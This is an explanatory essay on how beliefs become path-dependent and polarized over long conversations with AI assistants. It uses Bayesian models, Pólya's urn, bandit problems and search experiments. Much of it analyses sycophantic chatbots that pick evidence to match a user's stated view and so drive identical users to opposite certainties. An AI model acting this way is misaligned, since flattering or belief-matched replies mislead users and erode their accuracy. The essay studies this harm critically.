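# Path dependence and belief polarization in repeated conversations with AI assistants

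## What does it mean for a belief to depend on the path of a conversation?

A conversation with an AI assistant can run to hundreds of exchanges, and each answer depends partly on what the user has written so far. A belief that develops in such a conversation is path-dependent if chance events near the start, such as the wording of the first message, still affect what the person believes at the end. If this dependence is strong enough, people who start with the same opinion and reason in the same way can end up with opposite opinions.

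Suppose two people think vaccines are as likely to be safe as not. One tells an AI assistant that she has doubts about the flu shot. The other writes that his parents always called vaccines dangerous, but that he isn't so sure. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses these two openings to illustrate a model of a user talking with a chatbot. Her message suggests more worry than his, though they hold the same belief and on another day either could have sent the other's message. If the day's news includes a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, and a report of a child's severe allergic reaction, a sycophantic chatbot will mention the allergic reaction to her and the study to him. She becomes a little more worried and he a little less, and their next messages will probably show it. After a hundred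 rounds, some simulated users who started at even odds are nearly certain of the truth, and others are nearly certain of the opposite.

Real assistants may also respond differently to "I have doubts" than to "my parents say." *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which language models, the systems behind these assistants, deferred more to an opinion in the first person than to one in the third.

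### Prior, posterior and log-odds

A person's prior for a claim is the probability she gives it before a piece of evidence arrives. Her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. To get from one to the other she needs the likelihoods, meaning how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and how probable if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for this step, is simplest in terms of odds (the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it):

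posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. In the vaccine model the two likelihoods are 3/5 and 2/5, so a favourable item is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are safe as if they are not. A person who starts at even odds, 1 to 1, moves to 1.5 to 1, or 60%, after one favourable item. A second takes her to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. An unfavourable item would then divide her odds by 1.5, returning her to 60%.

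Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. An even prior has log-odds of 0; each favourable item adds the logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41, and each unfavourable item subtracts it. Getting from even odds to 99% takes twelve more favourable items than unfavourable ones. The prior is part of the same sum, but people tend to forget it. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives the example of a medical test whose positive result is 19 times likelier in people who have the condition. If only one person in a hundred has the condition, someone who tests positive has only about a 16% chance of having it.

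Adding up pieces of evidence is correct only if they are independent. If an assistant describes the same study three times, a user who counts it as three pieces of evidence will change their belief too much. Order makes no difference to a careful Bayesian (someone who updates by Bayes' rule), because a sum is the same in any order. Such a person's belief can depend on the path of a conversation only if the early steps change which evidence arrives later.

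### Path dependence, lock-in and sycophancy

The term "path dependence" comes from economics. *Path-Explosive Behaviour in Economic Time Series* (2026) summarizes work from the 1980s by Paul David and Brian Arthur, who described how small accidents can determine which technology wins a market, because early leads reinforce themselves. *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (2008) reviews several of the many definitions proposed since and adds the sensible condition that a process with only one possible final state is not path-dependent, whatever route it takes there.

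A belief is path-dependent if its final state depends on the order or chance outcome of early steps, and later evidence does not remove that effect. Anyone whose first search turns up a misleading article will be misled for a while, on any theory of learning, but if the tenth article corrects her, her final belief was not path-dependent. Early differences usually persist through positive feedback. The vaccine conversation has plenty of it, since the belief shapes the message, the message shapes the reply, and the reply shapes the belief.

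Lock-in is a stronger condition than path dependence. A belief is locked in when the user is nearly certain of it and the continuing process is unlikely to undo that certainty. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which concerns the development of AI technology, makes a similar distinction, using path dependence for how history channels a trajectory and lock-in for how hard a choice is to reverse. A user who is 70% confident because of one early reply is not locked in. A user at 99% needs twelve more contrary items than favourable ones to return to even odds, and she will see few contrary items if the assistant's replies follow her opinion.

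Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, support or flatter the user's stated view whether or not it is right. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, suggest an easy test, which is to ask an assistant whether movies are getting longer or it's just you, and then whether they are getting shorter or it's just you. The assistant is likely to say yes to either question. They attribute this tendency partly to training on human feedback, and Chandra and colleagues add that users tend to reward replies they find agreeable.

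A sycophantic reply can be true. The allergic reaction in the vaccine example did happen, but the chatbot chose to mention it because of what the user believed. Such evidence is belief-conditioned, meaning that its selection depends on what the user currently believes or says. Ordinary searching also produces belief-conditioned evidence, even without sycophancy. As Batista and Griffiths note, people who look up "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects" get results that match their wording. An impartial reply, by contrast, selects evidence without regard to the user's view. The impartial chatbot in the vaccine model, for example, picks one of the day's true items at random.

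### Three meanings of polarization

Researchers use the word "polarization" for at least three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

Polarization can describe a population whose opinions spread out. If a thousand people start out 50% confident in a claim, and five hundred end up at 10% and five hundred at 90%, they have polarized in this sense, whatever each of them read. The simulated vaccine users polarize in this way.

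Philosophers and psychologists often use "belief polarization" more narrowly, for cases where two people see the same evidence and move in opposite directions. The classic case is a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues, in which people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters crime read the same conflicting studies and came away further apart. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, show that this need not involve any error. In their example, two polling experts put a party's chance of winning an election at 5/12 and 7/12. Both then learn who won the primaries. The first expert thinks the party has picked its weaker candidate and drops to 1/3, while the second thinks it has picked its stronger one and rises to 2/3. Nielsen and Stewart prove that such a divergence occurs exactly when the evidence has a likelihood ratio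 below 1 for one person and above 1 for the other. So the two people's priors must already differ on how the evidence bears on the claim, even if both give the claim the same probability.

A single person can also polarize, by becoming more extreme. Batista and Griffiths cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. This doesn't show that people's views moved apart. If one person's confidence in a claim goes from 60% to 95% and another's goes from 70% to 95%, both are more extreme, but the gap between them has closed.

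"Belief polarization" covers the first two senses, in which people's beliefs about one claim move further apart, in the extreme case until they are certain of opposite answers. The two vaccine users resemble the spreading population rather than the polling experts, because they had the same prior and would have interpreted any given item the same way, but received different items.

### Why a fair process can still split people

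A Bayesian cannot expect new evidence to move her belief in a particular direction. If she expected to be more confident tomorrow, she would already have a reason to be more confident today. More precisely, her prior equals the average of all the posteriors she might end up with, each weighted by how probable she thinks it is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, or fair process.

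In the vaccine example, someone who is 60% confident gives a favourable item a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A favourable item would raise her confidence to 69.2%, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 50%. The weighted average, 0.52 × 69.2% + 0.48 × 50%, is 60%, her starting confidence.

Fairness fixes the average belief but not how widely beliefs spread around it. Liang presents a general result that any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior can arise from some form of evidence. People who start at 50% could all stay there, or half could go to 0 and half to 100%, and the process would be fair in both cases. Fairness also makes it unlikely that someone who is nearly certain will become unsure. Suppose a person at 99% in a fair process had a chance *q* of ever falling back to 50%. Her average belief could then be at most 1 − *q*/2, and since it has to stay at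 0.99, *q* can be at most 2%.

With impartial evidence, a person's belief stays the same on average only when the average covers both the case where the claim is true and the case where it is false. This is harmless, because within either case the belief moves on average toward the truth. If vaccines are in fact safe, for example, a favourable item arrives with probability 0.6 each time. A person who is 50% confident that they are safe then moves on average to 52% after one item, and later items continue the drift in the right direction.

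Choosing evidence according to the user's current belief can remove the drift. Batista and Griffiths analyse a user who voices a hypothesis with the probability she currently gives it, and a chatbot that draws its next example from that hypothesis instead of from the world. In the vaccine example, a user who is 60% confident that vaccines are safe says "safe" six times in ten, so a favourable item appears with probability 0.52. She expected that probability, but it is now the same whether or not vaccines are safe. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief across such users stays at the prior, and argue that each user meanwhile grows more certain. She could not detect the problem from the replies, since favourable items appear as often as she would expect from an impartial source.

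### When Bayesians come to agree

Some well-known theorems may seem to contradict this. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two people with different priors watch the same stream of data, and neither rules out anything the other thinks possible, then their forecasts of all future data converge with probability one. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes this as agreement among all "rational (and not too opinionated)" agents who have enough common data. An older theorem by Joseph Doob shows that a Bayesian's posterior almost surely settles on the right answer to a question if different answers would produce different long-run patterns of evidence.

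Either result can hold without the other. People may agree on what they will observe next and still disagree about what explains it, so two users could predict a chatbot's replies equally well and still disagree about vaccines. Doob's result doesn't require people to see the same evidence. Two people who receive separate evidence from the same world will each find the truth, and so agree. The privacy of conversations with assistants is therefore not enough to make people disagree permanently.

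But people who see the same evidence can be slow to agree. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* describes two people who watch tosses of the same coin. At first, one expects heads 11% of the time and the other 89%. By the lecture's formula, their forecasts for the next toss still differ by 12 percentage points after 50 tosses and by about one point after 600, which is more independent pieces of evidence than most conversations contain.

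The theorems also assume that the priors are compatible, meaning that neither person gives zero probability to something the other considers possible. Someone certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and someone certain of 75% will never reconcile, however the coin lands. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that a condition of this kind is essentially necessary for merging. Nielsen and Stewart think the condition assumes a great deal of agreement at the outset. They also caution that "with probability one" means according to that person's own beliefs, so it doesn't guarantee what will actually happen.

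Each person also needs a correct model of how the evidence arises. In one of Liang's examples, a signal appears two times in three, but the learner considers only the rates 4/5 and 1/2. She becomes certain of 4/5, the nearer of the two wrong answers. A wrong model can also keep someone from noticing that it is wrong. Suppose a user treats every reply as an impartial sample and gets twenty items in a row that favour vaccine safety. Even if vaccines are safe, an impartial source would produce such a run less than once in 27,000 tries, so she ought to suspect that someone is picking the items. But her model doesn't include that possibility, so Bayes' rule makes her 99.97% sure that vaccines are safe.

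The evidence must keep discriminating between the claim and its denial. A reply that would have been the same whether or not the claim was true has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds nothing to the log-odds. All replies from a chatbot that only echoes its user are of this kind. Finally, the theorems assume full memory, meaning that each new stage of evidence includes all the earlier ones. If old items fade from memory, the log-odds may stop growing and the user may never converge on the truth. If she remembers an item but forgets where she got it, she may count it twice.

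Models in which people become certain of opposite conclusions give up at least one of these four assumptions. Some give up compatible priors, or otherwise need the two people to start with different priors. These models explain why people who already differed stay apart or move further apart, but they don't explain the two vaccine users, who shared a prior and a way of reasoning. Those two must have diverged because of how the chatbot selected its evidence, what they took that evidence to be, or how much of it they remembered.

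## How can a fair random process carry identical people to opposite certainties?

The two vaccine users started at the same 50% and reasoned in the same way, and nothing in the chatbot favoured either answer. They could still end up far from where they began, because random ups and downs need not cancel over a long conversation. A simple game with coloured balls shows how this can happen.

### Pólya's urn

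An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with a new ball of the same colour. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) traces this scheme to the mathematician George Pólya, who meant it to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things.

The share of red balls in the urn is a fair process because, on average, the next draw leaves it unchanged. Suppose the urn holds five balls, three of them red. The next draw is red with probability 0.6, which raises the share to 4/6, and black with probability 0.4, which lowers it to 3/6. The expected share is therefore 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6. The same is true whatever the urn contains. With *r* red balls among *n*, the expected number of red balls after the next draw is *r* + *r*/*n*, and dividing by the new total, *n* + 1, gives *r*/*n*.

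Yet identical urns diverge. After one draw from the original pair, the red share is 2/3 or 1/3. After two draws it is 3/4, 1/2 or 1/4, with equal probability. After a hundred draws the urn may hold any number of red balls from 1 to 101, all equally likely. The share in each urn also settles, because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total. In an urn of a thousand balls, one draw moves the share by at most about 0.1 percentage points. Pemantle's survey gives the general theorem that the share in each urn converges with probability one to a random limit. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, that limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Pemantle remarks that people outside probability theory often need a long explanation before they believe this.

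Most of the spread comes from the first few draws. The first draw accounts for a third of the final variance between urns, and the first eighteen together account for 90%. If the first ball is red, red ends up in the majority in three urns out of four. Starting with ten balls of each colour weakens the influence of the early draws. The first draw then moves the share by 2.4 percentage points instead of 17, and if it is red, red ends up in the majority in only 59% of urns. The standard deviation of the final shares falls from about 0.29 to 0.11.

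Whether this counts as path dependence depends partly on the definition. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, argues that it doesn't, because the probabilities of later draws depend only on how many balls of each colour have come up, not on their order. Three reds followed by a black leave the urn in the same state as a black followed by three reds, and the two sequences are equally likely (each has probability 1/20). Page calls such processes "phat-dependent", using an anagram of "path". The urn does qualify under a broader definition that counts the chance outcomes of early steps as well as their order. The first red ball makes later red balls more likely, even though someone who already has the full tally learns nothing more from the order.

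Because the order of the colours is irrelevant, draws from all the urns that settle at, say, 63% red look exactly like independent tosses of a coin that lands red 63% of the time. Someone who sees only the list of colours cannot tell whether it came from Pólya's urn or from a coin whose bias someone picked at random beforehand. In the urn, however, the draws themselves produced the 63%, which nothing had fixed in advance.

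Pemantle notes that economists who rediscovered the random limit called it "lock-in". The lock-in is mild, since most urns settle at a middling share and only 2% end up more than 99% red or more than 99% black. Urns that also add balls of the opposite colour can instead settle at one half. Producing opposite certainties, rather than a spread of shares, requires another mechanism.

### A user with two hypotheses

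Let a user give probability *p* to the claim that vaccines are safe. Each round of her conversation has three steps.

1. She states a hypothesis, choosing "safe" with probability *p* and "dangerous" otherwise.
2. The assistant supplies an item typical of a world in which the stated hypothesis is true. If she said "safe", the item is favourable to vaccines with probability 3/5. If she said "dangerous", it is favourable with probability 2/5.
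3. She updates by Bayes' rule, taking the item for an ordinary sample of the evidence about vaccines.

At 50% she is equally likely to say either thing, so the first item is favourable half the time. She moves to 60% if it is favourable and to 40% if it isn't. After two rounds, 26% of such users are at 69%, another 26% are at 31%, and the other 48% are back at 50%, so the average is still 50%.

It stays there. At any belief *p*, the chance of a favourable item is 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), and Bayes' rule divides by this same quantity to get the user's new belief:

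belief after a favourable item = 0.6*p* ÷ [0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*)]

The new belief multiplied by its probability is therefore 0.6*p* in the favourable branch and 0.4*p* in the unfavourable one. Their sum, the expected new belief, is *p*, so belief in this conversation is a fair process, like the share in the urn.

This may look wrong because a user who leans toward "safe" says so more often and so gets more favourable items. The table shows what happens as favourable items increasingly outnumber unfavourable ones.

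| Lead of favourable items | Belief that vaccines are safe | Chance that the next item is favourable | Rise in belief if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 10 points |
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 9.2 points |
| 2 | 69% | 54% | 7.9 points |
| 4 | 84% | 57% | 4.9 points |
| 8 | 96% | 59% | 1.2 points |
| 12 | 99.2% | 60% | 0.25 points |

Favourable items become more common, but they also move her less. At 99.2%, a favourable item raises her confidence by 0.25 points and an unfavourable one lowers it by 0.38, but unfavourable items are rarer by just enough to keep the average steady. The lead is not held steady in this way. Near the top of the range it grows by about one item every five rounds, and a lead of twelve in either direction puts the user past 99% certainty.

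### Why belief cannot settle in the middle

A fair process that stays between 0 and 1 must converge to some value, by Joseph Doob's martingale convergence theorem. A trading argument shows why. If a trader could buy the user's belief like a share whenever it fell to 40% or below, and sell whenever it climbed back to 60% or above, each completed round trip would earn at least 20 points. The most the trader could lose is 40 points, on a last purchase that never recovers. No strategy makes money on average in a fair game, so the expected number of completed round trips is at most two (2 × 20 = 40). A belief that kept swinging between 40% and 60% forever would break this limit, and the same reasoning rules out endless swings across any other gap.

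A process can settle only if its steps keep getting smaller. In the urn, each new ball changes the share less as the pool grows, so the share can settle at any value. The user's hundredth piece of evidence still multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, just as the first did, and would move a belief of 50% by ten percentage points. Her steps become small only when her belief is close to 0% or 100%, so it can settle only at those extremes.

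Because the process is fair, the average belief at the end must equal the average at the start. Everyone ends at 0 or 1, so the fraction who end at 1 must equal the prior. If users start out 50% confident that vaccines are safe, half become certain that they are safe and half become certain that they are dangerous. If users start at 80%, four in five become certain that vaccines are safe.

This argument holds whether or not vaccines are actually safe. With impartial evidence, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether they are safe, because the lead grows without limit in the right direction, as Liang shows for the same two-hypothesis problem. If vaccines are safe, a user who starts at 50% and sees impartial evidence has less than a 1% chance of ever becoming 99% confident that they are dangerous, compared with about 50% in the conversation with belief-conditioned evidence.

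The argument also applies from any later point in the conversation, so a user's current belief always equals her chance of ending up certain that the claim is true. The change in her belief after an early reply therefore measures how much that reply matters. One favourable item at the start raises her belief from 50% to 60%. Once favourable items outnumber unfavourable ones by twelve, another adds only a quarter of a percentage point. By then, her chance of ever returning to 50% is about 1.5%, and her chance of ending up certain that the claim is false is half that.

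A ten-point shift, however, has only a small effect on where a user ends up. If two users both start at 50% and their first items differ, they end with opposite certainties 52% of the time, compared with 48% if their first items are the same. The first reply explains only 4% of the eventual variance between users, much less than the first draw from a small urn. The rest comes from the many small chance differences that follow. If each item were much stronger, with likelihoods of 9/10 and 1/10 instead of 3/5 and 2/5, the first reply would take a user from 50% straight to 90% and would explain 64% of the variance. The importance of the first reply therefore depends heavily on how much people learn from a single reply, but the eventual split between the two certainties does not.

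### The record looks like successful learning

Favourable items appear exactly as often as the user expects, and in this model neither their order nor an unusual run of them can reveal to her what the assistant is doing.

In the conversation, the chance that her first three items are all favourable is 0.5 × 0.52 × 0.538, or 14%. The chance would be the same if someone tossed a fair coin before the conversation to decide whether vaccines are safe, and the assistant then reported the evidence impartially. Three favourable items in a row would have probability 0.6³ = 21.6% if vaccines were safe and 0.4³ = 6.4% if they were not, which average to 14%.

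The two chances agree for sequences of any length, because each item arrives with the chance that her current belief gives it, and multiplying these chances gives the probability that her model assigned to the whole sequence before the conversation began. Her record therefore has the same distribution as that of someone learning a truth drawn once from her prior. In both cases, reversals are equally common, support builds up equally gradually, and belief takes about 60 replies on average to reach 99% one way or the other.

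Statisticians use this equivalence deliberately. In *Martingale posterior distributions*, Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) describe two ways to sample an unknown quantity. One is to draw it directly from the current distribution of belief. The other is to invent data one item at a time, drawing each item from one's current predictions and updating on it as though it were real, and to see where the estimate ends up. By a result of Doob's, the two methods give the same distribution. In one example, ten real observations, generated with a true mean of 2, gave an estimate of 1.84. They then ran the process many times, each time adding a thousand invented observations to the original ten. Each run converged on its own value, and the spread of these values closely matched the uncertainty left by the ten real observations.

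The method misleads nobody when used this way, because the statistician runs it many times and treats the spread of the results as a measure of how much is unknown. The user in a conversation has only one run, and she mistakes its result for a discovery.

Pólya's urn is another case of the same thing. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) explains that Bayesian statisticians read the urn as a description of learning, in which each white ball observed raises the probability that the next will be white, rather than as a physical process like contagion. Suppose a user thinks a coin might have any bias. She repeatedly names a bias drawn from her current belief, then sees a toss of a coin with that bias. Her forecasts for the next toss will move exactly like the share in an urn that started with one ball of each colour. She too ends up certain, but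 of one particular bias, whereas the vaccine user ends at 0 or 1 because she allows only two possibilities.

Doob's consistency theorem doesn't guarantee that she will reach the truth, because she is wrong about where her evidence comes from. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) reports critics' complaint that the theorem guarantees success only on a set of possibilities with prior probability 1. That limitation doesn't affect her, since she gave each answer 50% and one of them is true.

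A test of her reasoning would also miss this error. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes measuring belief entrenchment in language models' reasoning by checking whether the prior predicts which direction a belief will move. A Bayesian's prior should not predict this, so the regression coefficient should be zero. It is also zero for the vaccine user, because her expected change is zero at every level of belief. This kind of score can detect faulty updating, but it cannot detect that her evidence was selected to match her, because she updates on that evidence perfectly.

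We can see the damage only by comparing the user's beliefs with the facts. Suppose she is well calibrated at the outset, so that 70% of the claims she believes at 70% are true. If she accepted all of these claims without consulting the assistant, she would be right 70% of the time. After long conversations of this sort, she is certain about every claim. But she accepts 70% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones, and rejects the rest, so she is right in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases.

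### Batista and Griffiths's result and what it assumes

Batista and Griffiths state this result for sycophantic AI, with any number of hypotheses rather than two, and tested its predictions in an experiment. In their notation, a user who has seen some initial data states a hypothesis *h\** drawn from her belief. The chatbot answers with data from *p*(*d* | *h\**), the distribution that would hold if *h\** were true.

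The proof uses the same cancellation as the two-hypothesis case, but replaces the two terms with a sum over all the hypotheses the user might state. Each exchange starts in the same way, so the result holds for conversations of any length. After the initial data, the conversations bring a population of such users no closer to the truth.

This account requires the user to treat each reply as independent evidence about the world, when the reply depends on what she has just said. It does not require confirmation bias or wishful thinking. If she knew how the chatbot picked its items, she would realize that, once she has said "safe", a favourable item has a 60% chance of appearing whether or not vaccines are safe. Its likelihood ratio would then be 1, so she would stay at 50% however long the conversation went on.

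Some evidence suggests that people make this mistake. Batista and Griffiths cite research by Leung and Urminsky on one-sided searches like the one about caffeine, in which people neither recognized that their queries were biased nor corrected for it. However, a person who can see an assistant agreeing with her has a more obvious clue to the bias than someone reading a page of search results.

The second half of their argument, about the individual user, is less rigorous. They reason that she receives repeated samples from *p*(*d* | *h\**), so her belief will concentrate on *h\**, much as an impartial source would concentrate it on the truth. This is right if she settles on one hypothesis and keeps repeating it, but in the calculation for the population she draws a new hypothesis from her updated belief in every round. The convergence theorem shows that she becomes certain in this case too,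 but it does not show that she becomes certain of the hypothesis she stated first.

In the vaccine example, a user at 50% who opens with "dangerous" and repeats it in every message will end up certain that vaccines are dangerous. If she opens with "dangerous" but bases each later message on her current belief, she ends up certain of it only 52% of the time. Across many users, the two habits produce the same split, half at each extreme, and even the same distribution of records. But the opening message fully determines the outcome under the first habit, whereas under the second it has almost no effect and the outcome depends on the accumulated luck of the later replies. Real users presumably fall somewhere between the two.

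Exact fairness also requires her to sometimes voice the view she thinks less likely. When she is 60% confident that vaccines are safe, she has to say "dangerous" in four rounds out of ten. Many people would instead state whichever view they currently favour. Suppose she does this, and picks at random only at exactly 50%. At 60% she always says "safe", so favourable items arrive 60% of the time instead of 52%, and her average next belief is 61.5%. Her chance of ending up certain that vaccines are safe rises from 60% to 67%. Users who start at 50% still divide evenly between the two certainties, but an early lead towards either one makes that outcome more likely than it would be under exact fairness.

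The assistant can also make the process unfair. Batista and Griffiths's chatbot gives a typical example of whatever the user has proposed, which may well count against her view. Chandra and colleagues simulate a sycophantic chatbot that instead picks the most validating item it can offer, so the fair-process result doesn't directly apply to it.

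## What happens when people's own questions and choices decide what evidence they see?

A user's beliefs influence what she asks a chatbot, when she stops and whether she comes back. The evidence she sees therefore depends on her beliefs, even if the chatbot doesn't favour them. Economists and psychologists studied such choices long before chatbots existed, and found that people who start with the same belief can end up with different ones even when their source is honest.

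### Giving up too early

In a two-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses between two options with uncertain payoffs and learns only about the option chosen each time. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated a seller who doesn't know the demand for a product as such a player, since the seller can learn how a price performs only by charging it. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), Rothschild showed that even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn the true demand, an outcome called incomplete learning.

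In a hypothetical example, two people need answers to medical questions. A familiar website gives them a useful answer half the time. A new AI assistant gives useful answers 70% of the time if it is good and 30% of the time if it is poor. The assistant is good, but both people think this is only 60% likely, so they expect a useful answer from it 54% of the time and decide to try it.

The first person's first answer is useless. By Bayes' rule, her belief that the assistant is good falls from 60% to 39%. She now expects a useful answer only 46% of the time, so she goes back to the website. Using the website gives her no evidence about the assistant, so her belief stays at 39% permanently. The second person's first answer is useful, which raises his belief to 78%. A useless second answer would only bring it back to 60%, and he would keep using the assistant. He has an 82% chance of never giving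 up, in which case he becomes certain that the assistant is good.

Unlike in Pólya's urn, the order of events matters here, so this is path dependence even by Page's stricter definition. Someone who gets a useful answer and then a useless one is still at 60% and still asking, but someone who would have gotten the same answers in the opposite order stops asking before the useful one arrives.

People in this example quit as soon as useless answers outnumber useful ones. If the assistant is poor, they all quit eventually, and if it is good, 43% of them do. Averaged over both possibilities, about 66% of people end up 39% confident that the assistant is good, and the other 34% approach certainty, so the average belief is still the original 60%. Those at 39% have only a mild doubt that more evidence could change, but they stay there because they have stopped looking.

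So far both people have looked only one answer ahead. A more patient person would accept some bad answers to find out whether the assistant is good. If she values each future answer 10% less than the one before it, her best plan is to quit when useless answers outnumber useful ones by two, and she then abandons a good assistant 18% of the time. With a discount of 1%, she should wait until the gap is five, which lowers that risk to 1.4%. The risk reaches zero only if she doesn't discount the future at all, and someone casually trying a free chatbot is probably not that patient. Harrison and colleagues likewise call discounting crucial to a later pricing result by McLennan. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) cites a 1981 proof by Kelly that a standard optimal rule leads to complete learning without discounting.

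Learners who always choose the option with the better record so far do worse. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) notes that if the better option first returns 0 and the worse one returns 1, such a learner stays with the worse one permanently. This kind of failure remains fairly likely even if the learner starts with many samples of each option.

### Why the lasting errors are mostly pessimistic

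Someone who wrongly trusts a poor assistant will keep using it, get useless answers and eventually notice, but someone who wrongly distrusts a good one stops using it and so gets no such correction. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) illustrates it with restaurants. People go back to the ones they liked and find out if their first impression was too generous, but they may not give a good restaurant another chance after one bad meal.

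The effect can occur even when people only sample an option less, rather than avoid it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers a learner who draws two samples from a source whose true average is zero. She draws ten more if their average is positive, but only one more if it is negative. On average, the new samples shrink a first average of +1 to about +0.17, but shrink a first average of −1 only to −0.67. If the samples have a standard deviation of 1, the final average across all learners is −0.14, and 59% of learners end up with an average below zero.

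Naive averaging does not fully explain this, because it also happens to most Bayesian learners, who take the number of samples into account. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners' estimates are right on average, but that most of them are still too low, between 53% and 58% in his simulations. The pessimists have seen less evidence, so their beliefs are less extreme, and a smaller number of more confident optimists balance them out. The users of the medical assistant show the same uneven split.

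Denrell notes that the bias against a disliked option disappears as samples accumulate, so someone who dislikes a good assistant but still consults it once a month will eventually learn that it is good. The mistake lasts only if the person stops using the assistant entirely.

Denrell and March found that the bias works especially against risky and novel alternatives. Slower or less precise learners are less affected because they react less sharply to a bad start, but they also stay longer with options that really are bad. Forced exploration, which makes people try an option they would otherwise avoid, has a similar drawback. As evidence that people behave this way, Denrell cites experiments on risk-taking, work on why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, and field data on company executives. Applying the effect to AI assistants is a modest extrapolation.

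### Asking for what one expects to find

A learner can also stop learning while continuing to act and see the results. In one of Harrison and colleagues' examples, a seller knows that the chance of a sale at price *p* is either 1.4 − 0.9*p* or 0.8 − 0.3*p*. At a price of 1, both formulas give 50%, so the likelihood ratio is 1 whether or not the customer buys, and the seller learns nothing. A seller who is two-thirds confident in the second formula maximizes expected earnings from the next customer by charging exactly 1. If the seller considers only the next customer each time, neither the price nor the confidence will ever change.

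Some questions are like that price. The answer to "Has anyone fallen ill after a flu shot?" is yes whether or not flu shots are dangerous, because some people fall ill in any given week. Yet it is a natural question for people who suspect that flu shots are dangerous.

The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated this habit in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and invited them to discover the rule by proposing other triples. Many guessed something like "increasing by 2", tried triples such as 6, 8, 10, heard yes every time and became confident. The actual rule was any increasing numbers. They could have discovered their mistake only by trying a triple they expected to fail, such as 2, 4, 7. (Batista and Griffiths ran a version of this task with chatbots.)

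Wason saw this habit as a bias towards confirmation, but Klayman and Ha (1987) disagreed in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They called it a positive test strategy, which means examining cases where you expect to find the property of interest, and argued that it is often the best way to find out that you are wrong. Suppose 5 foods out of 100 give someone migraines, and she suspects five foods, three of them correctly. If she eats a food on her list, she has a 40% chance of exposing an error, because two of the five are harmless. If she eats one that isn't on her list, the chance is about 2%, because only two of the other 95 foods cause migraines. Klayman and Ha show that positive tests are more likely to expose an error whenever the property is rare and the hypothesis covers about the right number of cases.

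The strategy fails when the hypothesis is narrower than the truth, as in Wason's task, because every positive test then appears to confirm the hypothesis. The person asking about flu shots has this problem because she finds plenty of people who fell ill after the shot but never asks how many fell ill without it.

Klayman and Ha also describe an experiment by Tweney and colleagues that made Wason's task much easier. The experimenters labeled each triple DAX or MED instead of answering yes or no. People made even fewer negative tests than usual, but they had two hypotheses and ran positive tests on both. The equivalent for a chatbot user would be to ask for the best case that flu shots are dangerous and then for the best case that they are safe.

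### Searches that match the searcher's beliefs

In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) tested how this habit works online in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. They first asked 768 people what they believed about six topics, including caffeine, crime and nuclear energy, and then what search term they would use to learn more. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms favored one side, and this slant correlated weakly with the person's belief (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation rose to 0.34 when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of those people reported searching to confirm what they believed.

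To test whether search terms affect beliefs, Leung and Urminsky then assigned the terms at random. For example, some people googled "nuclear energy is good" and others "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, the two groups' beliefs differed in the direction of the assigned term, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. The wording alone did not produce the difference, since beliefs did not differ when the researchers gave people different search terms about caffeine but secretly showed them all the same balanced results.

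They repeated the test on four topics with replies from ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, and again found differences on all four. For gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, the gap was about half a standard deviation. Compared with the gap for Google, this was larger for crime, about equal for gas prices and much smaller for nuclear energy. The replies had this effect even though they mentioned the other side. For instance, the reply about caffeine's benefits warned of insomnia and a fast heartbeat.

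None of this yet shows that people's own searches preserve their differences in belief. In the most direct test, 751 people rated their beliefs about caffeine, searched, and rated them again. Among those who used their own search term, each point of difference in initial belief predicted 0.64 points of difference afterwards. Among those who had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks", it predicted 0.55. The contrast is statistically significant but small, and the direction of people's own search terms accounted for only about 0.045 of the 0.64. Most of the persistence had another cause, perhaps that people gave their old opinion some weight.

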